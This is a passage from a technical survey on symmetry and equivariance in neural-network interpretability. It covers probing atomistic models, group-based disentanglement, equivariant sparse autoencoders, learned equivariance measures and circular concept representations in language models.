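*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (Steier, 2026) tests whether a channel's type indicates its content, with scalar channels holding information about scalar properties and vector channels about directional ones. The test used MACE, a model with explicit irreps that had learned energies and forces from millions of structures. Steier trained linear probes, simple predictors that read a network's activations, on 2,000 small organic molecules. For the vector channels, the probes used only the vectors' lengths, which don't change under rotation. A probe's score, R², is the share of variance it explains.

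| Input to the probe | Gap between electron energy levels | Dipole moment |
|---|---|---|
| All of MACE's features | 0.786 | 0.499 |
| Scalar channels | 0.756 | 0.379 |
| Lengths of the vector channels | 0.337 | 0.586 |

The dipole moment measures how unevenly charge is distributed in a molecule, so it makes sense that the vectors predict it better. ViSNet, another model with scalar and vector features, does not show this division. Its scalars predicted the energy gap with an R² of 0.877, and its vectors with an R² of 0.018. Steier concludes that equivariance alone does not produce the division of information seen in MACE.

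The lengths also depend on the choice of channels. In the two-channel example, mixing changed them from 1 and 2 to 2.24 and 2.24, so a probe could score differently on two equivalent copies of a network. Using the squared lengths together with the inner products between channels would avoid this. Mixing changes that full set only by a linear map, which a linear probe can undo if there is no penalty on its weights.

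Steier's larger comparison measured how easily a probe could find information about a molecule's structure. A molecule's composition (which elements it contains and in what proportions) already explains 39 per cent of the variance in the energy gap. Steier therefore removed everything in the activations that composition could predict linearly, then probed the rest.

| Model | Equivariant hidden features? | Trained to predict | R² for the gap after removing composition |
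|---|---|---|---|
| PaiNN | Yes | Gap | 0.533 |
| PaiNN | Yes | Energy | 0.310 |
| MACE | Yes | Gap | 0.439 |
| MACE | Yes | Energy | 0.081 to 0.101 |
| SchNet | No | Energy | 0.262 |

The training target mattered more than equivariance. The MACE models trained on energy scored below SchNet, which uses only invariant features. The target's effect is partly expected, since a network trained to predict the gap has to make it easy to read in its last layers. These MACE models' low scores may also reflect poor features in general. Even before Steier removed composition, probes on them explained only 29 to 34 per cent of the variance in the gap, less than composition alone explained.

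The choice of probe could have reversed some conclusions. After the linear removal of composition, linear probes could no longer predict average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. Gradient-boosted trees, a nonlinear method, still predicted it with an R² of 0.68 to 0.95, because nonlinear traces of composition remained.

Non-scalar channels can be useful even when the final output is invariant. In *XANE(3)*, replacing them with extra scalars while keeping the number of weights nearly the same raised the error in the predicted spectra by about 20.6 per cent. This comparison doesn't show what any one of the channels represents.

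*Robust and Interpretable Adaptation of Equivariant Materials Foundation Models via Sparsity-promoting Fine-tuning* (Cho, Yi and colleagues, 2026) adapts models to new materials by changing only a small share of the weights. For transition metals, the pattern of changes showed an enhanced contribution from d orbitals, which are important in these metals' chemistry. Such a pattern can connect a type of feature to known physics, but several channels of that type may still be mixed together.

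### Disentanglement defined by symmetry

A representation is called disentangled if it keeps different aspects of the world, such as an object's position and colour, in separate parts. Researchers had no agreed definition of this until Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, proposed one based on groups. Suppose that the transformations of the world form a group G that splits into independent subgroups, G = G₁ × … × Gₙ. A representation is disentangled with respect to this split if:

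- the group acts on the representation;
- the map from states of the world to the representation is equivariant;
- the representation splits into subspaces, and each subgroup changes only its own.

Their example is a grid containing one object, which can move horizontally or vertically and change colour around a circle of hues. An object that leaves the grid on one side reappears on the other. With N positions in each direction and N colours, the group is a product of three cyclic groups. One disentangled representation is

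f(x, y, c) = (e^(2πix/N), e^(2πiy/N), e^(2πic/N)).

Each complex number is a point on a circle, like the cosine and sine pairs in the networks that learned modular addition. Moving right rotates only the first point, and changing colour rotates only the third. These rotations are all linear, so Higgins and colleagues call the representation linearly disentangled. A single point at the angle 2π(x + c)/N is equivariant but entangled, because a step to the right and a step in colour have the same effect on it.

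The definition also rules out some separations that seem natural, such as one subspace for each axis about which an object can rotate, because rotations about different axes do not commute. For example, a quarter-turn about the x-axis and then the y-axis sends (0, 0, 1) to (0, −1, 0), while the opposite order sends it to (1, 0, 0). Rotations in three dimensions therefore need one shared subspace, although they can still be separate from colour.

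Higgins and colleagues allow any basis within a subspace, so their definition leaves the same kind of freedom as Schur's lemma. The definition also depends on how the analyst splits the group. We could replace the subgroup of horizontal moves with one that moves the object and changes its colour at the same time, and still have a valid split. Higgins and colleagues call such splits unnatural and leave finding natural ones to future work.

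They also suggest that each cyclic group could split further whenever N is not prime, and give N = 4 as an example. That example is wrong, because a single step around a circle of four must be repeated four times to return to the start, while any element of a product of two two-element groups returns after two repetitions. A cyclic group splits only when N is a product of two smaller numbers with no common divisor above 1, as with N = 6.

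### Why still images are not enough

Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, proved that a collection of still images cannot determine how the group acts. Suppose an action changes an object's colour, cycling through red, green, blue in one world and red, blue, green in another. Both worlds can produce the same images, but a representation that is equivariant in one is not equivariant in the other. To distinguish them, a learner needs transitions, each consisting of an image, an action and the next image.

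Despite the theorem, a method can still happen to produce the right result with the help of other assumptions. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues trained an autoencoder on still images of an object moving on a grid, and its two coordinates matched the object's position up to scale. But the autoencoder did not capture that an object moving off one edge of the grid reappears on the other side. A second network learned this from transitions.

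A linear representation of this grid needs four dimensions, two for each direction of movement. With only one number per direction, a move would have to multiply that number by a constant. Since N moves return the object to its starting point, the constant can only be 1 or, if N is even, −1. The published proof overlooks −1, but that constant would only distinguish odd from even positions, which isn't enough to represent the full position.

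To learn the four-dimensional version, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues gave each action a trainable matrix that could change only two of the four dimensions. The learned matrices matched the ideal rotations with a mean squared error of about 0.0001. When each matrix could change all four dimensions, training still fixed the effects of the actions, giving a linear and equivariant representation, but it did not fix the coordinates, so the representation was no longer disentangled.

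In this case we could recover the separation afterwards. A horizontal move leaves every vector in the vertical subspace unchanged, so that subspace consists of the eigenvectors of the move's matrix with eigenvalue 1. The same calculation with a vertical move gives the horizontal subspace. This works because the two directions correspond to different irreps. It would not separate two objects that always move together, because they would give two copies of the same irrep.

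The definition also does not require a representation to contain any information. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues point out that a network mapping every state to the same vector satisfies it for every split of the group. The practical benefits were not large either. When they trained classifiers to infer which action had occurred between two states, disentangled representations helped if data or classifier size was limited, but all the representations reached 100 per cent accuracy with enough of both.

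### Sparse autoencoders that respect a symmetry

Most networks have no built-in rotational symmetry, but an analyst can build it into the tool used to study them. An ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) may need a separate dictionary direction for the same shape in each orientation. In *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Erdogan and Lucic (2025) instead train an SAE whose feature activations stay the same when the image rotates, and represent the rotation with a separate matrix M.

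Let h(x) be the network's activations on an image x in a standard orientation, and let gᵖx be the image after p quarter-turns. With encoder E and decoder D, the aim is

D(E(h(gᵖx))) ≈ h(x) and Mᵖ D(E(h(gᵖx))) ≈ h(gᵖx).

One version of the training minimises the error in the first equation directly. Two others reconstruct only the images in standard orientation and penalise differences between orientations, one in the feature activations and the other in the reconstructions. Erdogan and Lucic train M separately by minimising ‖h(gᵖx) − Mᵖh(x)‖². For reflections they add a second matrix. An earlier version of the work, *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, reported that one matrix could explain how activations change as synthetic images rotate.

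They compared M with the identity matrix, which predicts that turning the image changes nothing:

| Network and images | R² with the identity | R² with M | Share of the identity's error that M removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, shapes | 0.176 | 0.993 | 99% |
| Small fully connected network, shapes | 0.668 | 0.998 | 99% |
| Vision transformer, shapes | 0.950 | 0.981 | 62% |
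| ZooBot, galaxies | 0.908 | 0.942 | 37% |
| DinoBloom, blood cells | 0.777 | 0.883 | 48% |

The last three networks, all pretrained on large image collections, have high R² values partly because their activations hardly change when the image is rotated. A single matrix explains a much smaller share of the change that does occur than it does in the two small networks.

To test whether the features were useful, Erdogan and Lucic trained probes to detect properties of the images. For the shapes, they first kept only the SAE features that best distinguished the two answers. The scores below are averages over three networks, and a perfect score is 1. Each SAE could use eight features at a time, and some of the ordinary SAEs had four times as many features to choose from.

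| Property | Features kept | Best ordinary SAE | Best equivariant SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, in any orientation | 1 | 0.357 | 0.465 |
| Shape, in any orientation | 16 | 0.829 | 0.872 |
| Shape, in one orientation | 1 | 0.094 | 0.465 |
| Shape, in one orientation | 16 | 0.806 | 0.891 |

The equivariant SAE's largest advantage is in detecting orientation, but part of it may come from the design of the test. The features contain no information about orientation, which enters the reconstruction only through p. If p came from the known rotation of each image, as the equations suggest, the equivariant SAE had information that the ordinary SAEs had to extract from the activations. Its advantage is smaller in the results for shapes in any orientation, which are a fairer comparison. With reflections included, a wide ordinary SAE did better than the equivariant one at detecting a shape in a given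 position, 0.639 against 0.599.

The labels for galaxies and blood cells do not depend on orientation, so these tests avoid that problem. Probes trained on the equivariant SAEs' features were again the most accurate of the SAE probes, and on galaxies they matched probes trained on the network's raw activations when enough features were available. However, Erdogan and Lucic acknowledge that probes on raw activations often do better than probes on any SAE.

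The equivariant SAEs generally reconstructed activations less accurately than ordinary SAEs in the three pretrained networks, but tended to do better in the two small networks. On the galaxy data, the equivariant version with the best reconstructions gave the least accurate probes. In a synthetic test with known features, the equivariant SAEs recovered the true directions better when there were many features, despite larger reconstruction errors. Erdogan and Lucic therefore warn against using reconstruction as the main measure of interpretability. Their own measure, probe accuracy, tests whether features help predict a label, but not whether a person can understand them.

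## Do ordinary networks learn equivariant features?

A network with no built-in rotational symmetry can still learn rotated copies of a feature. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, found many such copies in InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Its architecture makes it equivariant to shifts but not to rotations, yet one layer has ten curve-detecting neurons, each with a different preferred orientation. According to *Curve Detectors*, each neuron responds less as a curve turns away from its preferred orientation, and together the ten cover every orientation. Rotating the image around a point therefore moves the activity there from one curve neuron to the next. The group of ten rotations acts on this family, at least approximately, by reordering its neurons.

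InceptionV1 also contains copies of features at different sizes and in different colours. In its middle layers, rotated copies become rarer and mirrored pairs, such as detectors for dog snouts facing left and right, become more common. This makes sense because photographs show dogs from both sides but rarely upside down.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a less obvious family of fifteen neurons. Each responds to fine detail on one side and smoother texture on the other, as at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. All fifteen get most of their input from the same two groups of neurons, one for fine texture and one for coarse, but in different spatial arrangements. AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet have similar families at about the same relative depth, so the family isn't specific to one training run.

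### Fewer weights to explain

The weights between two such families repeat. If T rotates every feature by the same angle, then

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)),

where W(a → b) is the small grid of weights from feature a to feature b, and the grid itself turns too. Olah and colleagues illustrate this with four early curve detectors, 90 degrees apart, that feed four later ones. Early curves excite the later detector with the same orientation and inhibit the one with the opposite orientation. An analyst who knows this rule has far fewer connections to explain:

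| Circuit | Connections without grouping | Connections with grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Four curve detectors to four curve detectors | 16 | 4, one per difference in orientation |
| Two evenly spaced families of ten | 100 | 10 |
| Two texture groups to fifteen high-low frequency detectors | 30 | 2 |

If each connection is a 5-by-5 grid, the first circuit shrinks from 400 numbers to 100. In the last circuit, the two remaining patterns are nearly negatives of each other, so one is almost enough.

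In an equivariant architecture this reduction is exact, but in an ordinary network the copies match only roughly. The only rotations that map a square grid of weights onto itself are quarter-turns, so the ten curve detectors cannot be exact copies. Olah and colleagues also warn that some families have "holes" where a copy is missing, and that one neuron may have slightly different connections from the rest. A complete description has to list these exceptions, which makes the reduction smaller.

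Researchers can test a short description of a circuit by rebuilding the circuit from it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set a network's weights by hand, and its curve neurons responded much like those in InceptionV1 across a range of radii and orientations. In a different test, Olah and colleagues trained a network in which half the neurons had to come in sets of 16 rotated copies. It learned counterparts of InceptionV1's detectors for curves, object boundaries and fur. Because the architecture guaranteed the rotated copies, the only evidence from this test is that the network learned similar features.

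### Fitting a map between features

Finding families by eye takes a lot of work, and it misses equivariance that mixes neurons instead of reordering them. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, proposed learning how a representation changes when the image does. If φ(x) is the list of a layer's features for image x, we look for a map M_g such that

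φ(gx) ≈ M_g φ(x)

for every image. *Towards glass-box CNNs* (2021) finds M_g by linear regression, and the matrix that Erdogan and Lucic fitted for their sparse autoencoders works the same way.

For the four rotated filters in the previous section, the M_g of a quarter-turn moves each response down one place and the last one to the top. Suppose the fourth filter is missing. Two patches can then produce the same three responses even though the fourth filter would have given 2 for one and 5 for the other. After a quarter-turn, the first filter gives those values, so no map, linear or not, can predict its response from the original three.

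A good fit for one transformation does not establish a group action. Applying the matrix for a quarter-turn four times should also return every activation vector to its original value. The fit must also hold on new images, because a large matrix can fit a small set of images perfectly.

### The rate at which equivariance fails

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured equivariance without fitting anything. Let g_t be a rotation by a small angle t, let ρ₁ be its action on the input, and let ρ₂ be the action that the output should show. The Lie derivative of a network f is

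Lf(x) = d/dt [ρ₂(g_t)⁻¹ f(ρ₁(g_t)x)] at t = 0.

The bracketed expression rotates the input, runs the network and undoes the expected change in the output. If f is equivariant, the result does not depend on t, so the derivative is zero. The local equivariance error is the average of ‖Lf(x)‖² over the data, divided by the number of outputs.

For example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + 2x₂² is not invariant under rotation. If ρ₂ leaves the output unchanged, the Lie derivative of f is 2x₁x₂, which is 6 at (3, 1) but 0 at (3, 0). Checking a single input can miss the failure, so the average over inputs is needed. The function x₁² + x₂² is invariant under rotation, and its Lie derivative is zero everywhere.

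The Lie derivative also obeys a chain rule, so the error of a whole network is a sum of contributions from its layers, each amplified or weakened by the layers after it. In convolutional networks, much of the error for small shifts came from downsampling and activation functions. Gruver and colleagues trace this to aliasing, which happens when a grid is too coarse for the pattern on it. For example, a wave with five cycles, sampled at eight points, looks like a wave with three cycles that moves left when the real wave moves right. ReLU causes aliasing because it creates sharp bends, which add high frequencies that the grid cannot represent.

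Gruver and colleagues then compared 410 image classifiers. More accurate models had smaller equivariance errors, and at equal accuracy convolutional networks were no more equivariant to shifts than vision transformers, which have no such symmetry built in. A filter that reduces aliasing lowered the equivariance error of a ResNet-50, but larger models, more data and newer training recipes generally had a greater effect. A pretrained transformer, trained further on randomly rotated handwritten digits, misclassified 1.14 per cent of them, compared with 0.68 to 2.28 per cent for six networks designed to handle rotation.

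This learned equivariance weakened on unfamiliar data, with larger errors on test images than on training images and the largest on medical images. The gaps were similar in convolutional networks and transformers, so convolution did not prevent them.

### Hidden features with an unknown rule

The Lie derivative requires the analyst to specify ρ₂. This is easy for a classifier's final scores, since rotating an image should leave them unchanged, but the right ρ₂ for a hidden layer may be unknown. In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) show the effect a wrong choice can have by comparing four networks that process sets of points in the plane. They use a version of the local error that is divided by the size of the output. As an alternative, they use centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the activations for original and rotated inputs.

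| Network | Local equivariance error | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant by design | 1.00 | 0 |
| Ordinary, trained on rotated copies | 0.37 | 0.009 |
| Ordinary, trained without them | 0.64 | 0.042 |
| Ordinary, untrained | 0.25 | 0.460 |

The exactly equivariant network ranks last on local error, and the untrained one ranks first because its output hardly changes with the input.

CKA avoids the choice of rule because it ignores rotations and reflections of the feature space. Schlesinger and colleagues derive it from a more general test. If a layer is equivariant, its responses to an image and to the rotated image must determine each other exactly. They tried the test on all 65,536 black-and-white images of 4 by 4 pixels. A filter for vertical edges changes sign under a half-turn, and it got the full score of 1 although nobody had specified the sign change in advance. For a quarter-turn,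 the filter scored only 0.195.

This condition is necessary for equivariance but easy to satisfy. Raw pixels satisfy it, since rotating an image by a quarter-turn loses no information. So does any layer that keeps all the information in its input, because we can undo the layer, rotate the image and apply the layer again, which defines an action on the features, though perhaps a complicated one. CKA is stricter because it requires the action to preserve lengths and angles, but raw pixels also get a perfect CKA score. We can therefore fit an equivariance that the network has neither learned nor used. Showing that the network learned it requires a comparison, such as the second and third rows of the table.

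Schlesinger and colleagues found that training on rotated data usually raised the final layer's CKA across six tasks involving images, fluids and materials. It did not raise CKA for colouring black-and-white photographs, perhaps because that task depends more on texture than on position. CKA fails to detect aliasing, the main fault that Gruver and colleagues found. Careless downsampling of one feature map raised a direct measure of equivariance error by 62 per cent.

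### Molecules without built-in rotation

The correct rules are known for molecules, which makes the test cleaner. In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) studied PET, a transformer that predicts energies and forces from atomic positions. PET has no rotational constraint and learns from randomly rotated examples. Domina and colleagues measured its equivariance error by rotating each structure in many ways, rotating the predictions back and taking their standard deviation. The median ratio of this error to the model's ordinary prediction error was 10 per cent for energy, 31 per cent for forces and 26 per cent for stress.

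They also divided the hidden features into irreducible representations. For example, the edge filter from the previous section gives responses of 8, −2, −8 and 2 over four quarter-turns of the patch, and these belong entirely to the type that turns like a vector. After ReLU the responses are 8, 0, 0 and 2, and their mean square is 17. The unchanging part, the mean of 2.5, contributes 6.25 of this, or 37 per cent. The part that alternates in sign contributes 13 per cent, and the vector-like part contributes 50 per cent. This method doesn't require assuming which type a feature should have.

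At first, PET's features were mostly scalars, and so were its force predictions for about 20 epochs. Then the vector part of the predictions suddenly dominated. In the trained model, the last hidden layer still contained many types not needed for the outputs, and the final linear layer filtered them out. So a network can give nearly equivariant outputs without sorting its hidden features neatly by type.

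Some types were hard to learn. Domina and colleagues gave PET an artificial target that changes sign when a molecule is mirrored. PET made no progress for about 120 epochs, until features with the same mirror behaviour appeared and the error fell steeply. PET failed to learn another target, a part of the electron density that varies rapidly with direction. It learned to predict zero, and its equivariance error fell because zero transforms correctly under every rotation. A low equivariance error is therefore informative only if the predictions are also accurate. Adding more detailed directional information to the input allowed PET to learn this target.

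*Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) scores models with built-in rotational equivariance above 0.98, but scores PET and two other unconstrained families near zero. This appears to contradict the results above, but a deviation from equivariance can be small compared with a model's prediction error and still be far larger than a computer's rounding error. A chemist may accept PET's deviations, but an analyst cannot accept them in a proof that treats all orientations as a single case.

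Adding rotated training examples reduces the deviations slowly. According to *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), the error from using randomly rotated copies is inversely proportional to the square root of their number, so reducing it to a tenth requires a hundred times as many copies. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) finds that unconstrained models often need more training epochs but run very efficiently once trained.

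### Circles in language models

Language models have symmetric representations of concepts as well as of space. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that the activations for the days of the week lie in order, roughly on a circle, and that those for the months do too. Moving forward one month corresponds to rotating the circle, as in the networks that learned modular addition.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive these circles from word counts. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and P_i and P_j their separate probabilities. Simple word-embedding models learn vectors whose inner products approximate a table with entries close to

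log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)).

Suppose this table gives each season a value of 2 with itself, 1 with its neighbours and 0 with the opposite season. Subtracting the average leaves 1, 0 and −1. These are the inner products of the points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), so the seasons lie on a circle. In general, if the words form a cycle and each entry depends only on the distance between its two words, the principal components of the embeddings are waves. For months, the strongest pair of waves gives the circle and the next pair bends it into a saddle.

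The circle depends partly on how often months occur with other words. Karkada and colleagues deleted all the entries for pairs of months from a table of word co-occurrences based on Wikipedia, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. This happened because many seasonal words carry information about the time of year. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August".

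Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the theory to other groups in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. If a group's transformations leave the co-occurrence table unchanged, the embeddings consist of entries of the group's irreducible representations. They tested this on the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. The group's transformations shift all chords by the same interval or apply an inversion that exchanges major and minor. The theory predicted the chords' positions in the leading plane with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. That plane shows the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory.

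They also reanalysed a language model's activations for 188 stars and constellations, which earlier work had found to lie on a sphere matching the sky. Besides the sphere, they found the more complex patterns that the theory predicts for a table that depends only on the angle between two objects. The evidence from text is weaker. They looked for the same structure in four astronomy books, chosen from 24 because their word counts correlated with true positions in the sky, so some agreement was to be expected.

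### Does the model use the circle?

Months form a circle even in a word-embedding model, which does no calendar arithmetic, so finding such a circle in a language model is not evidence that the model calculates by rotation. In InceptionV1, the weights provide some evidence that the network uses the symmetry among its features. Many boundary detectors in the next layer respond equally to high-low frequency detectors that face opposite ways, so their response doesn't depend on which side is fine and which is coarse.

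Researchers usually test this in language models by changing the activations. Engels and colleagues asked models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, then moved only the circular part of the activation to another day's position. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation. When they tried positions that matched no day, the angle largely determined which answer the model preferred.

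These experiments show that the model reads the day or month from the circle. They are weaker evidence that it rotates the circle to find the answer, because a model that recognised each position and looked up the result would also respond to the change. In 2026, Sheridan Feucht and colleagues concluded that Llama, Meta's family of language models, uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. On this account, the model could find the month five months after November by adding 11 and 5 to get 16, then converting 16 to April. It would use the circle of months to identify November but not to do the sum.

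Language models may use rotations even for ordinary addition. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that three language models represent a number by its size and its positions on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The position on the circle with period 10 gives the last digit, which is 7 for the number 37. When they replaced a number's activations with a fit that used only these features, much of the number's effect on the answer remained. They concluded that the models add by combining angles on these circles, but did not work out exactly how the layers do this.

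### Choosing the group

In all these studies, the researchers started with a group in mind, and real data fit any group only approximately. Storan and colleagues found that a table depending only on the distance between months explains 87 per cent of the variance in the real table. For the language model's sky, a table depending only on angle explains 49 per cent, which leaves much of the structure unexplained by the symmetry.

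A good fit also does not identify a single group. For Bach's chords, shifts alone explain 83.0 per cent of the variance with 26 adjustable numbers, while the larger group that includes inversions explains 82.2 per cent with 19. Adding transformations can never improve this kind of fit, because it forces more entries of the table to be equal. Since the fit alone always favours the smaller group, Storan and colleagues compared several hypotheses on held-out chorales. The larger group predicted these about as well as the alternatives and needed fewer chorales to do so. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords fitted nearly as well.

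Waves in the principal components do not prove that there is a cyclic group either. Karkada and colleagues show that historical years also produce waves, although years do not repeat and shifting any finite list of them by one year moves the last year off the end. Unlike cyclic data, the years form an open curve, and their waves do not complete a whole number of cycles.

LieGG, a method that Artem Moskalev and colleagues introduced in 2022, searches for the symmetry group itself. If a network's output is invariant under the small changes x → x + tAx, its gradient must satisfy ∇f(x) · Ax = 0 for every input. This equation is linear in the unknown matrix A, so one can solve for A using many inputs at once. For f(x) = x₁² + x₂², the solution is the matrix [0, −1; 1, 0], which generates rotations. But the method only finds symmetries that act linearly on the input, and it assumes an invariant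 output. When Schlesinger and colleagues applied it to a network whose output rotated exactly with its input, it did not detect the symmetry.
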